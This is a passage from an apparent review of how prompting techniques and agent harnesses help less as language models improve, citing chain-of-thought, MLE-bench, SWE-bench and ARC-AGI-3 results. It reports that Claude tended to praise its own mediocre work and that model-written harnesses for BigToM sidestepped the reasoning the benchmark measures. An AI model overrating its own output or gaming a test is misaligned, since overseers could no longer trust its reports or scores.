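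*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' answers to a problem about mixing drinks. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Given only the problem, the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B first answered 16, then calculated 15, then went back to 16. Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, wrote numbered steps without being asked to and reached 15.

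Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the difference, but they also ran both models and a third, Qwen2.5-7B, on the GSM8K test questions. The last column gives each model's best score when the prompt included up to 16 human-written solutions picked at random from the training set.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | With human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
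| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

The sentence added 14.1 points for Llama but only 2.3 for each of the stronger models. The human-written examples helped Llama almost as much but lowered the scores of the other two. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the examples' style and format distracted these models from the problem. A further test supports this. When the examples were the model's own correct solutions, Mathstral scored up to 83.6% and Qwen up to 89.6%, close to their results without examples.

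The results of such comparisons depend on how the grader finds the answer in the model's text. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number separately. A prompt can therefore appear to improve reasoning when it only makes the answer easier for a program to find.

### What the instruction still adds

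The three models in that test all date from 2024, and none of them reasons at length as o1 does. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke et al., 2025) reports an early result for models that do. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) summarises that result as minimal benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, because these models write a chain of reasoning whatever the prompt.

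*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, July 2026), a larger experiment, reached much the same conclusion. It compared eight ways of prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as medicine, physics and mathematics. It tested all eight on two groups of models, using the same questions and grading procedure throughout.

| Group | Direct question | With "Let me think step by step" |
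|---|---|---|
| Eight models without built-in reasoning | 48.3% | 52.7% |
| Four models that reason before answering | 70.8% | 70.7% |

The wording of the prompts that asked for reasoning hardly mattered. In the first group, five such prompts, including one that told the model to plan first, added between 3.9 and 4.7 points, and the differences between them could have been chance. None of the five made a measurable difference in the second group. A more elaborate workflow, in which the model wrote a background document and then answered from it, lowered the second group's score by about three points.

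These four numbers fit the pattern of absorption because the component helped the weaker models, the stronger ones did better without it, and restoring it did not improve results. But the two groups contain different models, mostly from different developers, rather than earlier and later versions of one system. The direct prompt also asked for only the answer letter, which may have held back models in the first group that would otherwise have written out some working, as Mathstral did.

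Preet and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off within the same model, using the direct prompt each time. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's score rose from 61.2% to 73.9%, almost three times the gain from adding the sentence in the first group. Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Trained reasoning can therefore raise scores far more than the prompt it replaced, but the gain depends on the model.

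Models now write out useful reasoning steps without being prompted to, but the steps still take time and money. With a medium reasoning budget, GPT-5.4 averaged 590 tokens of reasoning per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,611. Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 tokens per question on its lowest budget and scored the same as it had with no reasoning budget. Some control over reasoning has also moved from the prompt to a setting in the developer's service that lets users choose how much a model may reason, though Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off.

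Salah and Muneer tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. With reasoning on, the model succeeded in 87 of 156 attempts with a plain prompt and 85 of 156 when told to solve the problem step by step. With reasoning off, it succeeded in 23 of 312 attempts across both prompts. Salah and Muneer recommend plain prompts at moderate temperatures, where they led by two or three problems. But the step-by-step prompt led by three at the highest temperature, and the model tried each problem only once with each prompt at each temperature, so chance could explain both results.

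Telling a model to think step by step still helps in some cases. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long online discussions, step-by-step prompting added 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini reasons whether or not the prompt asks for it, so the instruction must have changed how it reasoned or answered. The average gain over all 18 models was only 2.4 points, and some models did worse.

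Results on programming tests are also mixed. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models on 350 quantum-programming exercises under seven prompting set-ups. Step-by-step prompting worked best for three models, two of which, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already been trained to reason. Another set-up worked better for each of the other 13. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that two small GPT-5 models wrote worse code under step-by-step prompting, and suggests that their training had already taught them to plan internally. The study could not test this explanation because these models do not expose the signals its analysis required.

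There is good evidence that later models have absorbed step-by-step prompting for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On other tasks, telling a model to work step by step has a small effect on average, but it can greatly help or hurt particular models, so developers still have to test it on the model and task they are using.

### One harness through three Claude models

Longer workflows are harder to study because a single run can take hours. The most detailed public account describes Anthropic's harness for long programming jobs. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) explains which parts he kept or dropped when moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6.

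| Part | Weakness it addressed | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Losing track, and finishing too early as the context window filled | Yes | No | No |
| Work on one feature at a time | Losing coherence on a large job | Yes | Yes, in "sprints" | No |
| Planner | Building too little from a short request | No: the user wrote a detailed specification | Yes | Yes |
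| Separate evaluator | Overrating its own work and missing faults | No | Yes, after each sprint | Yes, after each full round of building |

Sonnet 4.5 needed the resets because an agent that continued with a summary in place of its full history could keep its tendency to finish early. A reset avoided this by starting a fresh agent, but that agent depended on a complete handover note, and the resets made the harness slower, more complicated and more expensive to run.

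Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the company ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, which left the resets as "dead weight". Rajasekaran writes more cautiously that Opus 4.5 had "largely" removed the behaviour. Running the new model with the old component still in place is the right way to check whether the component helps, but neither account reports how often either model stopped early.

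For Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran added two agents, a planner and a separate evaluator. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. He told it to aim for an ambitious product and leave out technical details, since an early mistake in those would carry through to the code. The generator, which wrote the code, still worked on one feature at a time, now in sprints. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on what a finished feature had to do. Afterwards, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded four things, including functionality and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again.

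The evaluator was a separate agent because Claude tended to praise its own work, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. Early versions of the evaluator were still too lenient. They found real faults but decided that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for decisions he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before he found its grading reasonable. The finished evaluator therefore relied a good deal on his judgement.

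He compared the full harness with Opus 4.5 working as a single agent. Both received a one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games.

| Set-up with Opus 4.5 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent produced an application that looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness planned 16 features in ten sprints and produced games that Rajasekaran could play, though in one he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over. The evaluator had caught errors such as a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles that placed them only at the two points where the user pressed and released the mouse.

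The comparison shows that the harness as a whole was useful to Opus 4.5, but not which part helped. The harness also took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much, so some of the improvement could have come from working for longer. A single agent that kept testing and repairing its program for six hours would have been a fairer comparison.

### Removing one part at a time

Rajasekaran first cut the harness drastically while trying several new ideas. That failed, so he removed one part at a time and examined the effect on the finished application.

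Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was doing this. The company described it as better at planning, sustaining long jobs and finding its own mistakes, all of which the harness had been built to help with. He removed the sprints first. The generator now worked through the whole specification without a break, and the evaluator checked the application only after a full round of building.

He tested this version by asking it for a music production program that runs in a web browser. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. In the first round, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without being told to take one feature at a time.

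| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| Generator, three rounds | 3 hours 20 minutes | $113.85 |
| Evaluator, three rounds | 25 minutes | $10.39 |

The planner and evaluator together accounted for less than 9% of the cost, so removing them would have saved little. The $75 difference between the runs may not be due to dropping the sprints, because the earlier run built a different program with a different model.

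The planner and the evaluator still improved the result. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight away and built an application with fewer features. The evaluator found that users of the music program could not drag clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, because Claude cannot hear.

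Rajasekaran concludes that the evaluator's value depends on how difficult the task is for the model. With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle more of the same work reliably, and on that work the evaluator only added cost, though it still helped with the hardest features. A model can therefore absorb a component for easy tasks but still need it for difficult ones, and a developer who tests without the component only on easy tasks will drop it too early.

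One part of the harness grew during the simplification. Rajasekaran wanted the applications to contain their own AI agents, which could operate the program for the user. Claude's training data had little on this recent subject, so he wrote new instructions on building such agents and revised them repeatedly.

The evidence for absorption is weaker for the sprints than for the resets. To show that Opus 4.6 could do what the sprints did, Rajasekaran would need to run both models on the same request, with and without sprints, keeping the planner and evaluator each time. Instead, he describes Opus 4.5 with sprints on one request and Opus 4.6 without them on another. He writes that Opus 4.5 had needed the sprints, but the only Opus 4.5 run he describes without them used a single agent, with no planner or evaluator either.

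The account is also limited because it comes from an employee of the company that sells the models, covers a handful of applications, and gives no scores from independent judges. Rajasekaran assessed the results by using the applications and reading the logs, and he knew which version had produced each application. He would have noticed a broken game, but he could easily have missed a small loss of quality after removing a part. His observations are good evidence that a developer found some parts no longer worth keeping, but much weaker evidence that removing them did not reduce quality.

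### Letting the model filter its own tool outputs

A harness also controls what the model reads. Usually, the full result of every tool call goes into the context window, so an agent that needs one column of a large table has to process the whole table. A programmer can write a filter into the tool, but then has to guess what the agent will need.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes giving the model a tool for running code. The model can then write a short program that calls other tools, discards irrelevant output and passes results from one tool to the next. Only the program's final output enters the context window. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, this raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%.

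The model now writes filtering code for each task, whereas people used to write it in advance. The harness still has to run that code, so the gain required a new general-purpose tool as well as a capable model. Both conditions used Opus 4.6, so the 16.3 points measure a change of harness rather than an improvement in the model. The result shows that filtering by the model is better than no filtering, but Anthropic gives no score for a good hand-written filter to compare it with.

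Another BrowseComp comparison used the same harness with different models. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its budget for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember. The newer models may also have been better at searching, and separating the two effects would require scores without the summaries.

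Anthropic makes a similar point with notes that models kept while playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got no further than the game's second town. Its notes filled 31 files, and two of them, both on caterpillar Pokémon, were almost identical. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the game's badges. The better notes probably helped Opus 4.6 play better, but playing better also gave it more useful things to write down.

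The same approach can shorten hand-written prompts. Developers often put instructions for every possible task into a model's initial prompt. Anthropic instead recommends "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks. The model initially sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full file when needed. The model now chooses which instructions to read, though people can still write them.

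## Whether harnesses help stronger models less

Anthropic dropped its context resets and sprints when newer Claude models seemed to manage without them, but it published few scores showing how much either had helped. If models are absorbing the work of their harnesses, a given harness should help less as the model inside it improves. Several experiments from 2026 bear on this prediction, with mixed results.

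### Measuring what a harness adds

For a model m, the gain from a harness is

G(m) = score with the harness − score with a minimal harness

Both scores are percentages on the same tasks, under the same limits on time or computation. For a coding agent, the minimal harness could be a shell and a simple loop, as in *mini-swe-agent*. If harness components are being absorbed, G(m) should fall towards zero as models improve. A negative G(m) means the harness makes the model's results worse.

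G(m) can also fall when a model has absorbed nothing. A model that solves 95% of the tasks with a minimal harness leaves at most 5 points for any other harness to add. One way to allow for this ceiling is to divide the gain by the errors that were left to repair:

R(m) = G(m) / (100 − score with a minimal harness)

The figures below are invented.

| | Minimal harness | With harness | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
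| Weaker model | 40 | 70 | 30 points | 50% |
| Stronger model, harness as useful as before | 90 | 95 | 5 points | 50% |
| Stronger model, most of the harness's work absorbed | 90 | 91 | 1 point | 10% |

In the first two rows, the harness repairs half of each model's failures. The gain from the harness drops from 30 points to 5 only because the stronger model fails less often. In the last row, the harness repairs just one failure in ten, as we would expect if the model had absorbed what the harness does.

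R(m) also has weaknesses. When a model fails only 10 tasks out of 100, one lucky success changes R by 10 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for a model that fails 60. Some failures may be impossible to repair because the task's tests are faulty. If 4 of the 10 failures are like this, a harness that repairs 5 has fixed 5 of the 6 repairable tasks, but R is only 50%. The tasks that a strong model still fails also tend to be harder, so a harness may repair a smaller share of them even if the model has absorbed none of the harness's functions. A fall in both G and R is better evidence of absorption than a fall in G alone, but not proof.

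### Four research harnesses against a plain agent

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) makes the most careful comparison, in machine learning engineering. It tests four published harnesses and a plain coding agent with the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. The 30 tasks come from MLE-bench, which turns past competitions from the website Kaggle into tests for AI agents. The agent has to train a machine-learning model on a given dataset. The benchmark then compares the model's predictions with the human entries to determine whether they would have won a medal.

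The plain agent, Malena, works in a single session for the whole 24 hours. It can edit files and run commands, and it also has a few tools for registering submissions, checking the hardware and the remaining time, and running jobs in the background. If it stops early, it receives a short message with the time left.

The four published harnesses impose more structure. MLEvolve builds a tree of candidate scripts and uses fixed rules to decide which to improve, combine or debug next. In Arbor, a coordinator maintains a tree of ideas and executors test them. AiScientist has one agent that can delegate to subagents and keeps records in shared logs. ScienceFlow runs one or more exploratory workers from a written task plan.

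The table shows the share of tasks on which each system won a medal. A dash marks a combination the team did not report.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |

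With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals on 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 47.1% for AiScientist, the best of the four harnesses. With Kimi K3, Malena tied with Arbor. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist did slightly better than Malena, but chance could explain those differences.

Gemma 4 31B, the weakest of the four models, was the exception. With Gemma, MLEvolve's lead over Malena was uncertain in medals but clear in average rank. Gemma's results beat an average of 42.9% of human entries in MLEvolve and 32.4% in Malena. No other published harness had a statistically clear advantage over Malena with any model.

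MLEvolve ran with all four models, so its results give G(m) for one harness, with Malena as the minimal harness. The score here is the average percentage of human entries beaten.

| Model | Malena | MLEvolve | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4 | 42.9 | +10.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.5 | 42.5 | −16.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 69.7 | 54.3 | −15.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.8 | 63.9 | −8.9 |

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models to work as coding agents has replaced the structure that people used to design by hand. The change from a gain to deficits fits this explanation. But the decline is not steady, since MLEvolve's deficit is smallest with Kimi K3, the strongest model by this measure. The four models also come from different developers rather than being successive versions of one model. MLEvolve requires a complete script in a single reply, so the stronger models may have lost more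 from having no shell than from the tree search.

### Why a shell is different

The team measured the effect of a shell by comparing two setups, each with a six-hour limit. In one, the model received the task and an automatic summary of the data, and replied with a complete script. The harness ran the script and returned any errors for the model to fix. In the other, the model could explore the data, write files and run commands itself.

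Access to a shell and files had the largest effect in the study. It greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and it also helped Gemma. The final versions of the DeepSeek V4 models gained more from it than the preview versions did. The gain from a shell can therefore grow as models improve, because a model that has learned to use tools can do more with one. The prediction that gains will shrink applies to components that make decisions for the model, such as what to try next, not to those that give it access to files or commands.

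With a shell in place, most decision-making parts added little. The team had GLM 5.2 improve its solutions over a series of shorter sessions and tried four rules for choosing which earlier solution to start from, including one that ignored all earlier solutions. No rule was clearly better than another. Malena, which made these choices itself, won medals on 59.4% of 29 tasks, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than the four rules.

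Adding more agents did not help either. On 14 harder tasks, Malena alone won medals 55.7% of the time. Encouraging it to use subagents or running three copies in parallel made no clear difference. When the three copies could also send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%.

The records of Malena's runs suggest how the model managed without a search tree. With GLM 5.2 and with Kimi K3, Malena built one general program for the task and spent the rest of the time trying changes to it, reusing trained models and the same validation split. It tried techniques that were rare in the other systems' runs, and late in the run it focused more on combining its best models. The published harnesses assign these jobs to search rules and coordinators.

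A few small hand-built parts were still useful. When the team removed the tools for checking time and hardware and running background jobs, Malena's medal rate on the 29 tasks fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Removing only the background jobs did no harm, so the loss probably came from the missing clock and hardware readings. Automatic time reminders at fixed points lowered the rate by 10.6 points, which suggests that the agent needed to be able to check the time without being interrupted. In the shorter sessions, a set of six additions raised GLM 5.2's medal rate from 36.8% to 41.8%. Some of the same additions were useless or harmful in Malena's day-long session.

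### Costs and limits of the comparison

A harness that does not raise the score may still save money. With GLM 5.2, an average Malena run used an estimated $12.12 worth of tokens, about six times as much as AiScientist's $1.95. Malena sends its whole growing conversation back to the model at every turn, while AiScientist starts shorter conversations for separate pieces of work. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours adds $24 to $85, so the relative difference in total cost is smaller. The cost ranking can also change with the model. With Kimi K3, whose output text is priced higher, MLEvolve was the most expensive of the four systems tested.

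The comparison matched time and hardware but not tokens, so part of Malena's lead could come from doing more computation in the same 24 hours. Brilliantov and colleagues also note that MLE-bench uses public competitions, which the models may have seen in training, and that four of the 30 tasks had faulty data that the team had to repair. Many differences are also too uncertain to measure precisely. The team is more confident that Malena did at least as well as the published harnesses than about the size of its lead.

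The team also built Malena and might have tuned it more carefully than the other harnesses. To reduce this risk, the team fixed bugs in the others and tried alternative settings. Most of these settings made no difference, but lowering the amount of reasoning per call raised MLEvolve's medal rate from 0% to 25% on ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, because MLEvolve could then try more than three times as many candidates. The main results use the better setting. A similar undiscovered improvement could still change the ranking of the systems.

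A second benchmark gave a similar result. NatureBench asks agents to beat the published results of recent scientific papers, and the team ran 40 of its tasks with an eight-hour limit. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result on 21.7% of the tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist were almost level at about 27%, and MLEvolve reached 11.7%. Only each run's best score counted, so MLEvolve may have been at a disadvantage because it submitted its work for scoring less often than the other two.

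### Successive models on SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks allow comparisons between one developer's models over time. Guo and colleagues collected published scores on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the gains over *mini-swe-agent*, calculated from their figures, for three Claude models with the best of the fuller open-source harnesses and with Anthropic's own harness.

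| Model | *mini-swe-agent* | Open harness | G | R | Anthropic's harness | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 3% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

The gain in points shrank at every step with both kinds of harness. For the open-source harnesses, the share of errors repaired also fell sharply with Opus 4.5, where the fuller harness solved only four more bugs. But Anthropic's own harness repaired about a fifth of the remaining errors at every step, so its gain shrank mostly because there were fewer errors left to repair.

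The runs behind these figures differ in both harness and amount of reasoning. For the first two models, the best open harness was SWE-agent with extra tools, while for Opus 4.5 it was OpenHands. The pattern is similar if only OpenHands is counted, with a gain of 5.5 points for Sonnet 4 and 0.8 for Opus 4.5. The amount of reasoning matters more. The 76.8% score for Opus 4.5 comes from a run with extended thinking, and the same source gives 74.4% for a medium setting. If the medium setting is the right comparison, OpenHands repaired 12.5% of the remaining errors rather than 3%.

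Models from other developers do not follow one pattern either. Google's own harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 2 points, eliminating 8% of its errors. OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2, compared with 72.8% in *mini-swe-agent*, a gain of 7.2 points that eliminated 26% of the errors. Guo and colleagues attribute a 2 to 4 point advantage for the developers' harnesses on Claude and Gemini to choices such as prompt design, selecting among candidates and using more computation. They warn that the reported scores do not come from controlled experiments, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

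Faults in the benchmark make the highest possible score harder to determine. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and Opus 4.5 in *mini-swe-agent* would have had only 7 points left to gain instead of 23. Anthropic's harness would then have fixed more than half of the fixable errors. The true figure is uncertain because OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can help them pass even a faulty test.

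On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the choice of harness still makes a large difference to strong models. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 14.4 points more than the Terminus 2 harness. With GPT-5.2, the difference fell to 8.9 points, but Codex CLI corrected about a fifth of Terminus 2's failures with both models. Among the 20 models with results on at least three harnesses, the median difference between the best and worst harness was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. These ranges are not values of G(m), because a model's worst harness may be a poor fit rather than a minimal one.

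### Thirty-five releases around the same model

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with one fixed model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The software became much larger, but the share of bugs it solved did not improve significantly. Some early releases did better than later ones, and the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

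Releases with many new features tended to solve more bugs, but at a higher cost, while those with many repairs used more tokens without solving more. Changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context were the most likely to make results worse. The project's automatic checks missed every such decline that the team examined in detail, because they tested whether the software worked, not how well the agent performed.

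This experiment bears on whether a larger harness is better. It does not test absorption, because the model never changed and Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared full harnesses with each other rather than with a minimal one. Perhaps the first release already contained everything that helped this model, or useful and harmful additions cancelled out. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so the study could also have missed a small improvement. Some new features may serve purposes that the benchmark does not measure, such as security or connections to other software.

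The result still shows that when a new model is released with a larger harness and scores higher, the larger harness may not have contributed to the gain. A growing harness is also poor evidence that models still need one, since developers may keep adding parts that don't improve results.

### Supplied control on ARC-AGI-3

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) found that a hand-built harness still helped a strong model. He used ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Rodionov ran the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

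His general agent used OpenAI's Codex with a shell, files and Python, and ran the same code and prompts for every kind of task. His specialised agent was an updated version of one he had built for ARC-AGI-3. It organised the records of play by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked, and automatically restarted lost games. It contained no extra game rules or solutions. The general agent had received the same information about levels and restarts, and could have organised its work the same way.

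The table treats the general agent as the minimal harness. The last column compares the specialised agent's cost in tokens with the general agent's.

| Model and effort | General agent | Specialised agent | G | R | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57% | 53.19% | 25.6 | 35% | 6.8 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45% | 71.11% | 20.7 | 42% | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81% | 92.24% | 21.4 | 73% | 1.7 times |
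| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59% | 97.85% | 8.3 | 79% | 1.7 times |

The specialised harness added far fewer points for the strongest configuration, but the share of the remaining shortfall that it recovered rose from 35% to 79%. The shortfall includes wasted actions as well as unfinished levels, so the harness did not necessarily solve 79% of the unsolved games.

GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored higher in the general agent than GPT-5.5 did in the specialised one. But restoring the specialised parts improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score further, so by the strict test it had not absorbed the harness.

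To measure what one of these parts contributed, Rodionov added only the automatic restart to a version of the general agent. The model had already been instructed to restart after losing and to avoid restarting at other times. Having a script apply this rule every time closed between 34% and 60% of that version's gap to the specialised agent.

Rodionov made an even smaller change, replacing an instruction to keep working until the task was complete with one to stop and report any difficulty. A script then prompted the model to continue and reminded it of the goal, without offering advice. This raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and effort.

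On AGI Maze, a set of grid labyrinths, the new instruction raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons. When each labyrinth was attempted on its own, the gains were 0.7 and 3.4 points for the two GPT-5.5 settings and 2.9 and 2.5 points for the two GPT-5.6 Sol settings. The gains were not clearly smaller for the stronger model, and the 100% maximum cannot have limited them much, because the general agent's original scores there were between 51% and 69%. On Terminal-Bench, the instruction raised some scores slightly and lowered others slightly.

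Every improvement on ARC-AGI-3 and in the mazes came with higher average token use, so Rodionov could not separate the effect of better organisation from that of more computation. A general agent given as many tokens might have closed part of the gap. The differences also rest on only two or three runs of each set of tasks. The specialised agent's advantage is probably too large to be due entirely to chance, but a change of one or two points from the new instruction is less certain.

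The scoring rules may explain part of the contrast with the machine-learning tasks. On MLE-bench, an agent that abandons a bad attempt loses only time, so a model that searches haphazardly can still submit its best result. On ARC-AGI-3, every unnecessary action can lower the score, so a script that always follows a sensible rule is more useful there, even when the model knows the rule.

### Harnesses that strong models write for weaker ones

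In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In one kind of question, the model has to predict where a person will look for an object that someone else moved while they were away.

The builder, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, received 5% of the questions with their answers. It wrote a harness, tested it on those questions with the weaker model, examined the errors and revised it. The researchers then ran the finished harness on a test set of 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the four benchmarks without a harness and 91% with the best one, a reduction in errors of about 82%. That was the best of many runs, but every combination of builder and software that the researchers tried brought some improvement.

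Most of the improvement came from taking work away from the weaker model. The harnesses recognised the type of question, used ordinary code to keep track of events, and forced answers into the right format. Making the model reason for longer or give more answers contributed less. On one benchmark, BigToM, the builders found that the questions followed patterns regular enough for fixed rules to produce the answers, so the harness replaced the reasoning that the benchmark was meant to measure. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions about beliefs nested several levels deep and in some that required inferring a person's goal.

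The 42-point gain is not directly comparable with the others in this section, because the baseline was a model with no harness rather than one with a shell. With a shell, GPT-5.4-mini might have written some of the same code itself. The harnesses were also specific to these four benchmarks, and the builders had labelled examples to learn from.

Qian and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-mini gained more from harnesses than Gemini-3.5-flash, which was already better at these tasks. Absorption could explain this difference, but so could a ceiling effect, because the stronger model had fewer errors left to repair. The builders also wrote separate harnesses for each model. A cleaner test would run one finished harness, unchanged, on several generations of the same model. In the comparison runs without the harness, each generation would have a shell and an equal token budget.

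## Hand-built parts that stayed, returned or moved elsewhere

A better model does not always make a hand-built part unnecessary. AlphaZero learned chess and Go from little more than the rules, yet developers of other programs kept or restored some of the parts it had dropped. In the board game Diplomacy, an agent trained without human data played a strategy incompatible with those of agents that had learned from people. Other parts have moved into the services that AI companies run around their models, and models now write some of the remaining parts.

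### Chess search, Go inputs and human games of Diplomacy

Stockfish, the chess program that lost to AlphaZero, had two main hand-built parts, a formula for judging positions and a search through possible moves. In 2020, version 12 gave most of the judging to a small neural network. The Stockfish project reported that, against its predecessor, this version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. The formula still judged positions where one side was far ahead, until version 16.1 dropped it in 2024. The first networks had learned from Stockfish's judgements, so some of the knowledge in the formula had moved into the training data. Later networks also learned from Leela Chess Zero, which never had such a formula.

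The search stayed in Stockfish. It skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move, and it follows many hand-written rules about which moves to examine less deeply. One reason to keep it is that a program can verify a forced checkmate by following the moves, whereas a network can only estimate whether it works. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search remained well below the level of Stockfish, which labeled its training data. The other reason is that Stockfish can search fast. Its network runs on an ordinary processor and avoids repeating most of its first layer's calculations after each move, so the program can evaluate far more positions per second than one with a large network.

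The amount of training required also explains why Go-specific inputs returned. David Wu's program KataGo learned from self-play much as AlphaZero did, but Wu gave its network extra facts about the board. One input marked stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, a forced chase that can run diagonally across the whole board. A single stone on the far side can reverse the outcome. A short program can play out the chase exactly, while a network has to learn the pattern from many games.

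Wu reported in 2019 that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. The Go-specific inputs explain only a small part of this saving, since they made learning roughly one and a half times as fast in Wu's tests. He attributed much of the total saving to changes that would also help in other games. His results do not show that a network trained with AlphaZero's resources would need the inputs. A part that is useful to a developer with 30 processors can be unnecessary for one with 5,000.

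In Diplomacy, self-play may not be able to replace human data. Seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time, and nobody can win without cooperating with others for a while. Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, studied the version in which players cannot talk. Their agent learned entirely from self-play and became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, they found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games, and they concluded that self-play alone may be insufficient for superhuman play.

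In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent, so a program can look for it without knowing how people play. A seven-player game can have several stable ways of playing, and the best choice depends on what the others do. Similarly, cars that learned only from each other might all settle on driving on the left, which would be unsafe in a country where people drive on the right. They could not learn which side people use by practicing more among themselves.

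Bakhtin and colleagues restored the human data a year later in an agent called Diplodocus. It learned through self-play, but its training discouraged it from straying too far from a policy that imitated human players. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating. The human games were useful because the goal was to play well with people, and people's habits can't be derived from the rules of Diplomacy.

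### Memory supplied by the developer's service

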